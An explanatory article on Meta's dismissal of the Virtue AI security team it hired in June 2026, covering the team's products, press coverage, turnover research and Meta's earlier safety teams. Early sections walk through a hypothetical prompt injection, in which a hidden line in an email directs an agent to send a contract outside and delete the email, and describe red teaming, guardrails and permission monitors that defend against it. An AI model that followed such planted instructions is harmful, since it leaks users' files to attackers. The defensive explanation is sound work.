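# Meta's dismissal of the Virtue AI team and what it says about the company's approach to AI safety

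## Virtue AI and Meta's reasons for hiring its team

Virtue AI is a San Francisco startup that sells software for testing and protecting AI systems. In June 2026, Meta hired three of its four founders and some of their colleagues to work on the security of AI agents, AI systems that act for a user by, for example, reading files, sending messages or running commands. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Meta was letting the group go. What this reveals about Meta's approach to AI safety depends partly on the team's expertise and on why Meta hired it.

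### The founders and their company

Four academics, Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, founded Virtue AI in 2024. According to *Virtue AI*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's main investors, Li was chief executive, Guestrin was chief scientist, Koyejo was chief responsible AI officer and Song sat on the board.

The three who later went to Meta had built their careers studying how computer systems fail under attack. Song is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research ranges from network security and applied cryptography to deep learning. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dawn X. Song* lists a MacArthur Fellowship among her awards. Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, works on how to measure whether machine-learning systems deserve trust. Li's honours include a Sloan fellowship and the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for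 young AI researchers, according to *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a profile published on 14 July 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone.

All three co-wrote DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark that Virtue AI has advertised on its homepage as the research behind its products. DecodingTrust tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since overtaken, on eight properties, including privacy, fairness and resistance to hostile inputs. GPT-4 did better on ordinary tests but was easier to mislead with prompts designed for that purpose, probably because it followed instructions more exactly. This difficulty persists because a model that gets better at following instructions can also get better at following an attacker's.

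Virtue AI grew out of such problems in commercial use, where its founders had seen security failures that they thought companies could have prevented. *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (Axios, April 2025) gives the example of an Air Canada chatbot that described a nonexistent bereavement discount, which the airline then had to honour. The article also reported that Virtue AI had raised $30 million, had 20 staff and hoped to reach about 50 by the end of the year. Uber and Glean, a maker of workplace software, were early customers.

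Several leading AI labs were also customers by then, though Axios did not name them. Gold reports that Virtue AI had done work with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Such work can range from a short trial to a deep partnership, so the report is weak evidence of how much the labs relied on Virtue AI, but it does show that Meta's direct competitors had found some use for the company's work.

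### One malicious email

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to go through the morning's email and draft replies. One message looks like an ordinary note from a supplier, but below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added instructions for the agent to find the latest contract in the user's files, send it to an outside address, and then delete the email.

The user cannot see the line, but the agent can because it reads the text without the colours. Its language model receives the user's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably marks the user's instructions as different from a stranger's. If the model treats the hidden line as part of its task, the agent sends the contract and removes the evidence. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. In a chatbot, as Leiphone points out, the same trick mostly spoils an answer,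 but in an agent with access to files and email it can trigger a real action.

Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do, could have exposed the problem before release. Virtue AI automated this work, which people can also do by hand. In April 2025 the company said that its tool, VirtueRed, covered more than 320 categories of risk. It later built Agent ForgingGround to test agents in more than 50 simulated workplaces, with imitations of Gmail, Google Docs and PayPal, according to a company release that SecuritySenses republished. A testing program could plant hundreds of versions of the supplier's email in the imitation Gmail. It might move the hidden line into an attachment, translate it, or present it as a notice from the IT department. After each run the program records whether the agent sent the contract. The developer then knows which versions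 work and can retrain the model or make the agent ask before it sends a file.

That list covers only the attacks that a person or program tried, so companies also want protection after launch. A runtime guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use and blocks unsafe ones. Here it would scan the supplier's email before the model received it, looking for text addressed to the agent rather than the recipient. It would also scan the outgoing message and might detect a confidential contract in the attachment.

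Such a check has to be fast because it runs repeatedly during a task. Virtue AI advertised its guardrail models as more than 30 times faster than the alternatives, which it didn't name. The check also has to avoid false alarms on ordinary email requests such as "Please forward the contract to our lawyers." This work is harder at Meta's scale. A guardrail that wrongly stopped one message in a thousand might be tolerable at a small firm, but over a billion messages it would wrongly stop a million.

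A monitor of tools and permissions compares what the agent is about to do with what the user has allowed, so it doesn't need to spot the suspicious sentence. The user asked for draft replies, so the agent may read mail and write drafts. If it tries to open the file store, write to an outsider or delete a message, the monitor blocks the step or asks the user to confirm it. Virtue AI's product for this, AgentSuite, appeared in January 2026. One of its modules sits between agents and MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach other applications (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AgentSuite also checks the descriptions of applications that MCP servers supply to agents, because an attacker can hide an instruction there, as in an email.

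Permissions can also fail to stop a leak. If a user asks an agent to send someone a contract and the agent sends it to the wrong person, reading the file and sending it are still both legitimate steps. Leiphone similarly argues that each action in a chain may look reasonable alone while together they leak data, so a security system has to follow the entire sequence.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Security, in the distinction that Leiphone attributes to Li, concerns whether the system withstands attack and misuse in real conditions. Li thinks the two are hard to separate once agents can act, and the email example shows why, since an agent that is trying to help can still end up serving the attacker. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Red teaming can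 help with all three, but most of what Virtue AI sold to businesses was for security. The team's commercial record is therefore much more relevant to Meta's ability to protect its products than to how Meta would handle a dangerously capable model.

### The hire

Axios broke the news on 25 June 2026 in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. It had seen an internal Meta post announcing that Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not disclose the terms or how many people were joining.

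In the post, Meta explained the hiring by saying that it was shipping AI products "to billions of people" and building "increasingly capable agents", and it called keeping those systems safe, reliable and trustworthy "foundational". Axios added a second motive, the growing concern about AI safety in a month when Anthropic had pulled back its latest models, which were subject to a US export-control order. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also describes the order. The passages Axios quoted from Meta's post don't mention Anthropic or Washington, so the link between the hiring and those events is the journalists' interpretation.

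Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the division that builds Meta's most capable AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created it in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the division took in the company's existing model and product teams and FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and added a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang led MSL with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, who ran AI products and applied research. According to Urwin's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, MSL had four teams from August 2025, with Friedman leading products and Rob Fergus leading FAIR.

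Li and Song were to report to Friedman and Koyejo to Fergus, which put the founders in two different branches of MSL. Li and Song would be close to user-facing products, and Koyejo would be among researchers. Going by the reported structure, none of them would be in the new lab that develops the next models. People can work together across branches, but the arrangement fits Meta's stated reason for the hire, since a team that protects agents in use belongs near the people who ship them.

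Song's job may have extended beyond security. Four days after the Axios report, which mentioned no job titles, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) identified Song as Meta's new vice president of AI research.

Meta hired Virtue AI's team without buying the company. In a team hire, a large company takes on a startup's founders and staff as a group, while the startup keeps its name, contracts and remaining employees. Meta had done the same in March 2026 with Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reported that Dreamer's investors would get their money back, although Meta kept the terms of both deals private. It is not publicly known whether Virtue AI's investors received anything or whether Meta obtained a licence to use the startup's software. The value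 of a team hire lies mostly in the people, so a company that lets them go soon afterwards may keep little of that value.

According to a Leiphone profile, Meta was a Virtue AI customer before the two companies discussed joining forces. Leiphone reports that Meta had its own security staff and did not need another single-purpose tool, but became interested in the team after using its products for a while. If that is right, Meta already knew the team's work first-hand when it hired them, though only as a customer.

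In this account, both sides were drawn to Meta's plan for personal agents that would learn a user's preferences and carry out tasks across many applications. Such an agent is a far larger version of the email example. It has to identify whom it is acting for and what it may do without asking, and someone has to be able to trace its actions afterwards. Virtue AI had spent two years on these problems for banks, insurers and technology companies, and Meta offered it the chance to build its solutions into products with billions of users.

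Other companies had shown interest, though Leiphone does not name them. The team hesitated, considering how free they would be to do research, whether the group would stay together, and what would happen to their products and the customers who relied on them. They cared most about whether they would shape Meta's core systems or work only on peripheral ones. They chose Meta because its product plans, its security needs and the place it offered them in the organisation best suited their experience.

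The profile is sympathetic and was written about eleven weeks before the news of the dismissal. It follows Li's point of view closely and presents the move as a sign that AI safety was shifting from the margins of the industry to its centre. It is better evidence of the team's hopes than of Meta's promises. But the worries it records are specific, and nobody yet had a reason to invent them to explain a failure.

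### Virtue AI after the founders left

The startup continued without them. *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*, an undated release from the summer of 2026, named Sohaib Shaikh chief executive of the company, which four professors had started, and confirmed that Li and Koyejo were leaving. Shaikh had joined as head of sales only that April, after more than eight years at the software company C3 AI. He now led the company with Daniel Le, who had joined early that year and stayed on as chief financial and operating officer.

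The release does not mention Song, perhaps because Song was listed as a board member, not a manager. Nor does it mention Guestrin, the founder Axios did not include among those going to Meta. Virtue AI claimed 600 percent growth in a year but did not specify what had grown. It continued to offer the products it had launched in 2026, including AgentSuite and Agent ForgingGround.

It named no customers, referring only to "leading AI labs and enterprises", so the position of Anthropic and OpenAI is unclear. Both compete with Meta, and a red-teaming supplier can learn a lot about where a client's models fail. With Li and Koyejo gone from the startup, the two labs could keep buying its software without dealing with Meta employees, but the startup had lost much of its research talent.

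## The dismissal and how the press read it

Semafor published its exclusive on the afternoon of 2 October 2026. Gold's source was Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who confirmed that the company was letting go of people it had hired from Virtue AI. The dismissal is therefore well established, since Meta had nothing to gain from inventing a failed hire. The reasons for it are much less certain because the only public explanation comes from Meta.

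### Stone's statement

Stone's quoted explanation was, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." The better-known part, that Meta blamed clashing work styles, is Gold's paraphrase, and Stone may have used milder or more specific words.

In the quoted sentence, Stone blames nobody and doesn't explain what the plan was. "Arrangement" could mean the team's jobs or the underlying deal between Meta and the startup. The team had hoped to shape Meta's core systems, according to Leiphone's July profile. If Meta mainly wanted help getting products ready for launch, both sides could truthfully say the plan failed but have different plans in mind.

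Gold's headline describes Meta as "parting ways" with Virtue AI, which sounds mutual, while the article's first sentence describes Meta as "letting go" of employees. The second wording is more informative because it makes clear that Meta made the decision, though some of the team may have wanted to leave anyway. The headline could also mislead readers about who was involved, because Virtue AI was by then a separate company under a new chief executive. Meta could dismiss Virtue AI's former staff and still buy the company's software.

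Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. Stone did not mention security, the team's main field, but "AI safety" can include it, so the omission may mean nothing. The statement also does not establish who took over the team's work. A company could employ many people on alignment and biological weapons and still have too few testing its email agent against hidden instructions.

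### Semafor's interpretation

Gold also wrote that the departures "show" a company that has not yet settled its approach to AI and AI safety, "amid" new demands in Washington for rules. This is Gold's interpretation, not part of Stone's statement. "Show" is too strong, since a company with a settled strategy can also make a hire that fails. "Amid" is more careful because it places the dismissal and the calls for regulation in the same period without implying that one caused the other.

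Meta's other plans that year are better evidence for this reading. In June, Zuckerberg told employees that the company had made "mistakes" in reshaping its workforce around AI and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The report appeared twelve days before the news that Meta was hiring the Virtue AI team.

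Meta reversed course again in the summer. Under an internal plan called Project OT, it had explored cutting some teams by up to 60 percent and having AI do the work, but it cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. Stan (2026) reported this in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, published by the technology site The Next Web on 31 August, about a month before Semafor's article.

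Meta therefore hired agent security specialists while its expectations of agents were changing. Suppose that in June its managers plan an autumn launch for an agent that reads a user's mail and pays bills. The new team starts designing a monitor that checks every payment against the user's permissions. By August the agent is making too many ordinary mistakes, so the managers postpone the payment feature and move engineers to fixing them. The monitor no longer has a launch date, and the team's requests for engineers compete with more urgent work. The resulting arguments could feel like a clash of work styles to everyone involved. Stone's description of the friction and Gold's explanation of its cause would then both be right.

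This sequence is hypothetical, and the evidence for it is indirect. Project OT concerned Meta's own staffing, and agents that cannot replace employees may still be good enough to offer to consumers. Unreliable agents also arguably need more security work. Meta changes its plans so often that almost any dismissal would come shortly after a change. The reversals make it more plausible that Meta's strategy was unsettled when it dismissed the team, but they don't show that this affected the decision.

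Zuckerberg's promise covered company-wide layoffs, so letting one group go did not break it. If Meta kept the promise, the Virtue AI team lost their jobs because of a decision about them in particular, not in a general round of cuts. Stone's explanation also suggests this.

The other half of Gold's reading, the calls for regulation, also has a problem. In June, Axios and Hutchinson had both linked the hire to Washington's export-control order against Anthropic, so journalists presented government pressure as background to both the hire and the dismissal. But if pressure gives a company a reason to hire security experts, more pressure should give it a reason to keep them. Explaining the dismissal would require a further assumption, for instance that Meta had come to expect different rules or had found another way to meet them.

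### The follow-up coverage

The Korean news site iNews24 published its own version about 13 hours after Semafor's article. Jeon (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* ("Meta dismisses AI safety experts three months after hiring them"), credited Semafor and offered no separate evidence about the dismissal. As background, the article gave Meta's stated reasons for the hire in June and mentioned Song's post as co-director of a Berkeley centre for responsible, decentralised intelligence.

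Some details changed in the retelling.

| Detail | Gold | Jeon |
|---|---|---|
| State of the dismissal | Meta "is letting go" of the staff | Meta "recently" dismissed them |
| Time since the hire | Four months | A little over three months |
| Work that continues at MSL | Safety, alignment and frontier risk, in paraphrase | Safety, alignment and "risk management"; the headline has "AI safety research continues" in quotation marks |
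| Virtue AI's past work with NIST | Unspecified work | Projects related to AI security |

The most important difference is in the headline, which puts quotation marks around a promise about safety research. Gold had paraphrased Stone and mentioned a focus, which could mean research, product testing or policy. "Risk management" is also vaguer than "frontier risk". The English wording is the better basis for holding Meta to Stone's assurance.

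Jeon also framed the event differently. The article's photograph shows Zuckerberg talking with President Trump after a White House lunch for the heads of AI companies on 29 September, three days before the news broke. It ends with the dispute over safety rules and the speed of development, and Zuckerberg's view that developers should set their own pace. Jeon neither claims nor gives evidence that the team lost their jobs because Zuckerberg dislikes outside regulation, but a reader could easily conclude this from the photograph and the ending.

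Press descriptions of the team had also shifted. In June Axios called Virtue AI an "AI security startup", although Hutchinson already expected its founders to improve Meta's "AI safety protocols". Gold used both "safety" and "security" for the company, and Jeon's headline called the staff "AI safety experts". The founders' research justifies either term, but the dismissal sounds like a retreat from caution about dangerous models if the staff were safety experts, and like a staffing problem in a product group if they were security specialists. Given what Virtue AI sold and where Meta placed Li and Song, "security" is the more accurate word for most of the work Meta hired them to do.

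### One source for the dismissal

The evidence for the dismissal itself is one journalist's exchange with one spokesperson. Jeon's article adds almost no confirmation because it is based on Semafor's report. If Stone left out the real reason, Jeon repeated the omission, and so would any other article based on that report.

The hire is better documented than the departures. Axios saw the internal post in which Meta announced the hire to employees. A similar post about the departures would be valuable because colleagues who had worked with the team would recognise a false explanation, but none seems to have reached the press.

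The team's side is also missing. Jeon quotes none of its members, and no public statement by Li, Song, Koyejo or their colleagues about the dismissal seems to have attracted press attention. The latest detailed account of their thinking appears to be Leiphone's profile, written when the move still looked like a success. No named outside expert appears to have published an analysis of the dismissal.

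The team's silence is weak evidence that they agree with Stone. People who leave a large company may have signed a contract limiting what they can say, or may still be negotiating their terms. Academics whose students and colleagues apply for jobs at Meta have another reason to avoid a public quarrel.

### The missing facts

Even the length of the team's stay is uncertain. Axios reported the hiring on 25 June and Semafor reported the dismissal on 2 October, 99 days later, or three months and a week. Gold's "four months" probably counts the calendar months from June to October. Neither figure measures how long the team worked at Meta. Axios wrote that the founders "are joining" and described their reporting lines in the future tense, so some of the team may have started later. Meta may also have told them of its decision well before the news came out. If the team started on 6 July and heard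 the decision on 14 September, for example, it would have had ten weeks, which is very little time to build protections for products with billions of users.

It is also unclear how many people left and whether all three founders were among them. Gold reports that Meta dismissed "employees it hired" from the startup, which could mean all of them or only some. Jeon, retelling Semafor's story, names Li, Song and Koyejo as people who joined in June but doesn't specify who left. Jeon also gives no headcount, and probably would have included one if Semafor's story had.

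Knowing who left would help locate the problem, since Meta had placed Li and Song on the product side and Koyejo in research. If only the product group left, the trouble most likely came from its relationship with the product managers. If Koyejo left as well, either the trouble reached two branches with different heads, or someone above both heads decided to end the whole arrangement. If Song left, Meta also lost the person Hale had named as its vice president of AI research.

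Only political events that happened before Meta told the team could have influenced the decision. If Meta told them in early September, the decision could not have been a response to the White House lunch at the end of that month, even if news reports place the two close together.

The biggest unknown is what the clash was about. "Work styles" could cover how quickly people write code, how freely they publish research, or who may delay a product launch. A dispute about publishing would mostly concern the team's academic habits, but if managers had refused the team's request to hold back an agent that failed its security tests, the dispute would have been about safety.

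## Meta's explanation of clashing work styles

Meta's explanation could be true. The Virtue AI team came from a startup and from universities, and Meta split its founders between two branches of a company with about 70,000 employees. Such moves often go badly, whatever the newcomers work on. The more often they fail for reasons unrelated to safety, the less this dismissal shows about how Meta treats safety.

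### How long acquired staff stay

Large technology companies have long bought startups to hire their staff. Zuckerberg once said, "We buy companies to get excellent people." Kim (2020) quotes the remark in *Organizational Mismatch* and tests how well this way of hiring works.

Kim, a management researcher then at the University of Pennsylvania, used US Census records that follow workers from one employer to the next. The study covers 3,700 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011 and the roughly 230,000 people who moved to the buyers through them. New staff tend to leave more often than established staff, so Kim compared this group with 1.6 million people the same buyers had hired in the usual way in the same year. Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender.

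In the first year, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of ordinary recruits. The gap narrowed later, probably because people find out quickly whether a new employer suits them.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most of a startup's staff learn about the sale after it is settled. To test this, Kim scored each company by how many of its former employees had left for startups rather than established firms. Acquired workers were especially likely to leave if their old company scored higher than the buyer. This mismatch widened the gap in departure rates between acquired workers and ordinary recruits by roughly half in the first year. It made almost no difference among the recruits, presumably because they had known what they were choosing.

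One of Kim's interviewees, whose startup was bought by a large technology firm, said it took months to learn the buyer's processes, language and rules. The interviewee also complained that big companies care most about avoiding mistakes. A security team at Meta might well have complained that the company cared too little about avoiding them, since the team's job is to find mistakes and the product managers around it are in a hurry to launch.

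Ng and Stuart (2022) also found much higher turnover among acquired employees than among hired ones. Their study, *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, matched two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies to more than 30 million résumés. The difference in turnover was larger for people in senior jobs and for people with advanced degrees. The Virtue AI founders are professors who ran a company, so they belong to the group with the largest difference.

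The way the buyer absorbs a startup also matters. A later version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap where the founders stayed together and where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Meta hired three of the four founders but put them under different heads inside an existing division. Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir (2023), in *Acqui-hires*, looked at founders directly and linked their early exits to a mismatch between what a team knows and how the buyer integrates it, such as when the buyer scatters a team with disruptive know-how. It is debatable whether Virtue AI's methods were disruptive in this sense, but the team had worried before joining about whether it would stay together.

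All this supports Meta's account. The main difficulty is that Kim's theory assumes acquired workers did not choose their new employer, whereas the founders picked Meta over other interested companies. By Kim's reasoning, the founders should behave more like ordinary recruits, though their junior colleagues may have had less say. Kim left founders out of the main analysis because they have more choice, but the results held with them included, so choice may matter less than the theory implies.

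### What the rates imply for 99 days

The news of the hire and the news of the dismissal were 99 days apart. If departures are spread evenly over the year, Kim's rate for acquired workers gives

0.34 × 99 / 365 ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 percent. The same sum for ordinary recruits gives about 3 percent. In a group of ten acquired workers, one departure within 99 days would therefore be unremarkable.

Meta made a decision about a group, so its members' departures were not independent. If they had been, and each person had a 9.2 percent chance of leaving, the chance that three particular people would all leave would be 0.092³, or about 1 in 1,300. For ten people, it would be less than 1 in 20 billion. Because the departures were not independent, these low odds are not evidence of anything sinister. The useful number would be the share of team hires that the employer ends within about three months,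 but nobody seems to have published one.

Kim's records can't supply it because they don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer dismissed. Kim also left out anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters, partly to exclude staff the buyer never meant to keep. That removed roughly 10 percent of the acquired workers, and it would probably have removed someone who stayed 99 days. Kim counts by calendar year, so a worker who arrives in 2005 and leaves during 2006 still counts as employed in the first year.

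Pay is another reason to doubt that a three-month stay is ordinary. Buyers often give acquired staff shares in stages, typically with none until the first anniversary. In Kim's data, the highest earners left more often than other acquired workers, but only from the second year, which suggests that many wait for the shares. If the Virtue AI team's undisclosed terms were typical, the founders had a strong financial reason to put up with an awkward manager until June 2027.

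Given this research, friction between the team and Meta was quite likely. The research gives less support to the idea that friction normally ends in dismissal after three months, because it mostly describes people who become unhappy and quit.

### Turnover and unrest at Meta

Meta's recent history helps its case more. In August 2025, less than two months after Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the division, according to a summary by TipRanks. Most were long-serving employees, and Meta called some attrition "normal for any organization of this size". Two newcomers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had each stayed less than a month, The Decoder (2025) reported. Very short stays at MSL therefore had precedents with no known connection to safety.

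The Decoder also relayed a Financial Times report that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed about how fast to push towards superintelligence. Meta denied it and spoke of "manufactured tension". In the Virtue AI case, by contrast, Meta itself brought up a clash. A clash with departing staff is much less embarrassing than one between the chief executive and the head of AI, so Meta's openness about it is not necessarily a sign of unusual candour.

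In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, reported that the cuts fell on FAIR and on the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab, which builds the large language models, kept hiring. Wang promised in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Eight months later Meta placed Koyejo in FAIR and Li and Song on the product side, two of the areas it had cut. Security reviewers tend to add conversations, because someone has to explain the fault they found, argue about how serious it is and decide whether to delay a launch. A manager who took Wang's memo seriously could have found such a team exhausting without having anything against security.

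The upheaval of 2026 was much larger. Zuckerberg and his deputies had conceived Project OT at a retreat in January. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reported that Meta cancelled the project's second wave on the night of 19 May, five weeks before news of the Virtue AI hire. The first wave went ahead the next day. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that same week, according to Stan. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* reported that the restructuring, together with earlier transfers and cuts, would affect about a fifth of the workforce.

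Employees openly revolted against some of those moves. The Applied AI unit, with 6,500 engineers and product managers, supported Meta's AI research, and much of its work was producing training data. Employees said they had been told to join or quit, according to the Free Press Journal. In June one of them interrupted a livestream open to thousands of colleagues to insult a senior AI executive. Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that staff called the unit "the gulag" and that even Meta's chief technology officer had described the reorganisation as "atrocious". The article appeared a week before the news that the Virtue AI team was joining.

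The share of favourable answers in Meta's company-wide staff survey fell from 74 to 55 percent, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarises the Reuters findings. Meta was also replacing groups of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder", and a single head could oversee 30 to 50 staff. By June, at least 11 units, including research teams, had adopted the system. Some pods remained after Zuckerberg dropped the second round of layoffs, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

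Nobody has reported whether the Virtue AI team worked in pods, but the system could easily grate on career specialists. A researcher who had spent ten years studying attacks against machine learning would become one builder among many, reporting to someone managing 40 other people. Orosz (2026) argues in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that until about April Meta had given engineers real freedom and had balanced speed with stable systems. The article is openly hostile to the changes, but if it is even half right, Meta worked differently by the time the team joined than it had when the team was a supplier.

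Reuters also found that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms had risen 220 percent in a year, while changes that reached users had risen only 36 percent. Serious technical and security incidents were up 40 percent, and staff spent 70 percent more time resolving them. In June hackers exploited a new AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. Virtue AI sold protection against almost exactly this kind of failure. Meta had good reason to tolerate some friction with the people it had just hired to fix this problem, so either the clash was serious or Meta valued the team less than its June announcement implied.

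The best-known individual exits are poor comparisons. Emily Dalton Smith left about two months after Meta put her in charge of product work on its internal AI tools, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*. Her time in that role was even shorter than the Virtue AI team's stay, but she had worked at Meta since 2015 and knew its methods well. Andrew Tulloch, one of the highest-paid researchers in the industry, left in September 2026, eleven months after joining from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant, and that the reason for the departure was unclear. Meta does not appear to have pushed either of them out.

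Short stays also happen outside Meta. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and had moved to Meta by August. Researchers with many offers have little reason to stay where they are unhappy. The Virtue AI case is still unusual because Meta ended the arrangement.

### Dreamer and Scale AI

The fairest comparison would be with Meta's other team hires, especially Dreamer's in March 2026. No public account seems to cover what has happened to Dreamer's staff. If most of them were still at Meta in October, it would be harder to blame the dismissal on the practice of hiring whole teams, but Meta's explanation would look much stronger if they had gone too.

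Scale AI, which supplies training data, is a rougher comparison. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg brought in its chief executive, Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer in June 2025, and Albergotti still described Wang as the leader of TBD Lab fifteen months later. Wang stayed at Meta through the layoffs, the revolt and the reported quarrel with Zuckerberg. But he had arrived with authority over the whole division and could change its methods, while the Virtue AI founders had to adapt to methods that other people set. This difference fits the research on lost autonomy, which *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) names as one of the main reasons startup staff leave, though one success and one failure can't establish a pattern.

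### What the clash may have been about

A dispute about pace can also be a dispute about safety. Suppose the team tests a Meta email agent with 300 malicious emails, and the agent follows the instructions in six of them. The product manager wants to launch to one percent of users on Monday and fix the fault within the week, but the team wants two more weeks before anyone outside the company uses the agent.

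The manager will remember the argument as one about pace and the researchers as one about safety, so both could sincerely call it a clash of work styles. The important questions are what the six failures would have allowed an attacker to do and what the manager knew when insisting on Monday. If the agent could only write drafts that the user had to approve, a quick trial was a reasonable risk and the team was perhaps too cautious. If it could send files or make payments, the manager was knowingly exposing users to theft. The test results and the written launch decision would settle the matter, and without them even a truthful account from either side would be hard to interpret.

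The dispute might equally have been about who had the final say. Many companies let a security team advise on a launch but not stop it. The founders wanted to shape Meta's core systems, and may have assumed that this included the power to hold back an unsafe product. If they had that power under Meta's offer letters or launch rules and a manager overruled them, the clash was about Meta's commitment to its own safeguards. If they had only an advisory role under those documents, the two sides had probably misunderstood each other in June. That would be a hiring failure, but it wouldn't settle whether advice is enough protection for products of this size.

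The team and Meta may also have clashed over publishing. Academics build their reputations on papers, and a paper on how to attack AI agents is most useful to other researchers when it names the product and describes the method. Meta's lawyers would want the product fixed before publication, and its managers might not want the paper published at all. A delay of a few months for repairs is normal in computer security. A permanent ban would be more worrying, because it would keep customers and other companies from learning about the weakness. Evidence of such a clash could come from Meta's review rules, a paper the team withdrew, or a paper that appears soon after its members are free to publish.

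The cause could also have been far more mundane, such as a quarrel about office days or meetings, which would reveal almost nothing about Meta's approach to safety. Someone who spends two days a week with students can be a valuable adviser but frustrating as the head of a product team. It isn't public whether the founders took full leave from their universities, but teaching timetables for autumn 2026 would be a simple way to check.

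Stone's words don't show which of these possibilities is true, since Meta would probably have said something similarly bland in any of these cases. Meta's later conduct is more informative. If it soon hires other specialists in agent security, gives them the same task and lets them delay launches, the problem was most likely with these particular people or with the way Meta brought them in. If it leaves the Virtue AI team's work undone, or lets managers decide whether their own products are safe, the explanation about work styles becomes much harder to believe.

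The order of events would also help. A complaint about missed deadlines in July, followed by a dismissal in September, would fit Meta's account. If Meta dismissed the team a few days after it had objected in writing to a launch, that would not fit, unless Meta could show that it had already made the decision. The Muse launch in early September is an obvious one to check, because the team had come to Meta to protect products like this public AI assistant. No report has connected the team with that launch, but both Meta and the team's members could easily say whether they had any part in the safety review.

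## The view that losing the team is a warning sign

In June Meta told its employees that keeping its AI systems safe was "foundational". By early October it was letting go of specialists it had hired to do that. A reader could conclude that Meta considers the work unimportant, since companies usually put up with a difficult team when they badly need what it does.

This view is an inference from the events, and no named critic seems to have argued it publicly. Gold reads Meta's strategy as unsettled, which is milder because the company may yet decide to take safety seriously. However, Salib (2024) made the same argument about OpenAI in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, within about a week of two resignations from its safety staff.

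A company can value a job and still dismiss the people who do it, just as a hospital that depends on surgery may dismiss a surgeon. To treat the dismissal as a warning sign, a critic also has to show that Meta let the work lapse or never gave it much support. Nobody has reported who took over the team's tasks, so the best available evidence is how Meta treated earlier staff who did related work.

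### Meta's earlier safety staff

In 2018 Margaret Stewart, a vice president at what was then Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team to look for ways new products might harm society. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, and consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts. In 2021 Stewart explained in a blog post why the team's work gave grounds for optimism.

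Meta closed the team a year later. Taylor (2022) reports in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that most members would move to other jobs in the company, but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a place. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's objectives.

Taylor connects the closure with cost-cutting. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink. But closing this team can't have saved much, because Meta had more than 80,000 employees and most of the team's two dozen members were going to stay on the payroll. So although the shortage of money explains why Meta was looking for cuts, it doesn't explain why Meta chose this team.

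The Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023. Its work included more than 20 "system cards", public documents that explain how AI selects what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Benzinga, summarising Insider's reporting, noted that the team had to compete for resources and that some insiders thought the cards had taken too long. By then the team had shifted towards compliance, checking that products obey the law. Jerome Pesenti, a former head of AI at Meta, called that change "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

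Meta had laid off some of the team earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. It then moved most of the remaining members to the group building generative AI products, such as chatbots and image tools, and the others to AI infrastructure. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reported that Meta said it wanted these people closer to the development of its main products. In another part of the statement, quoted by Verdict, Meta promised to keep investing in safe AI and said the change would help it "scale".

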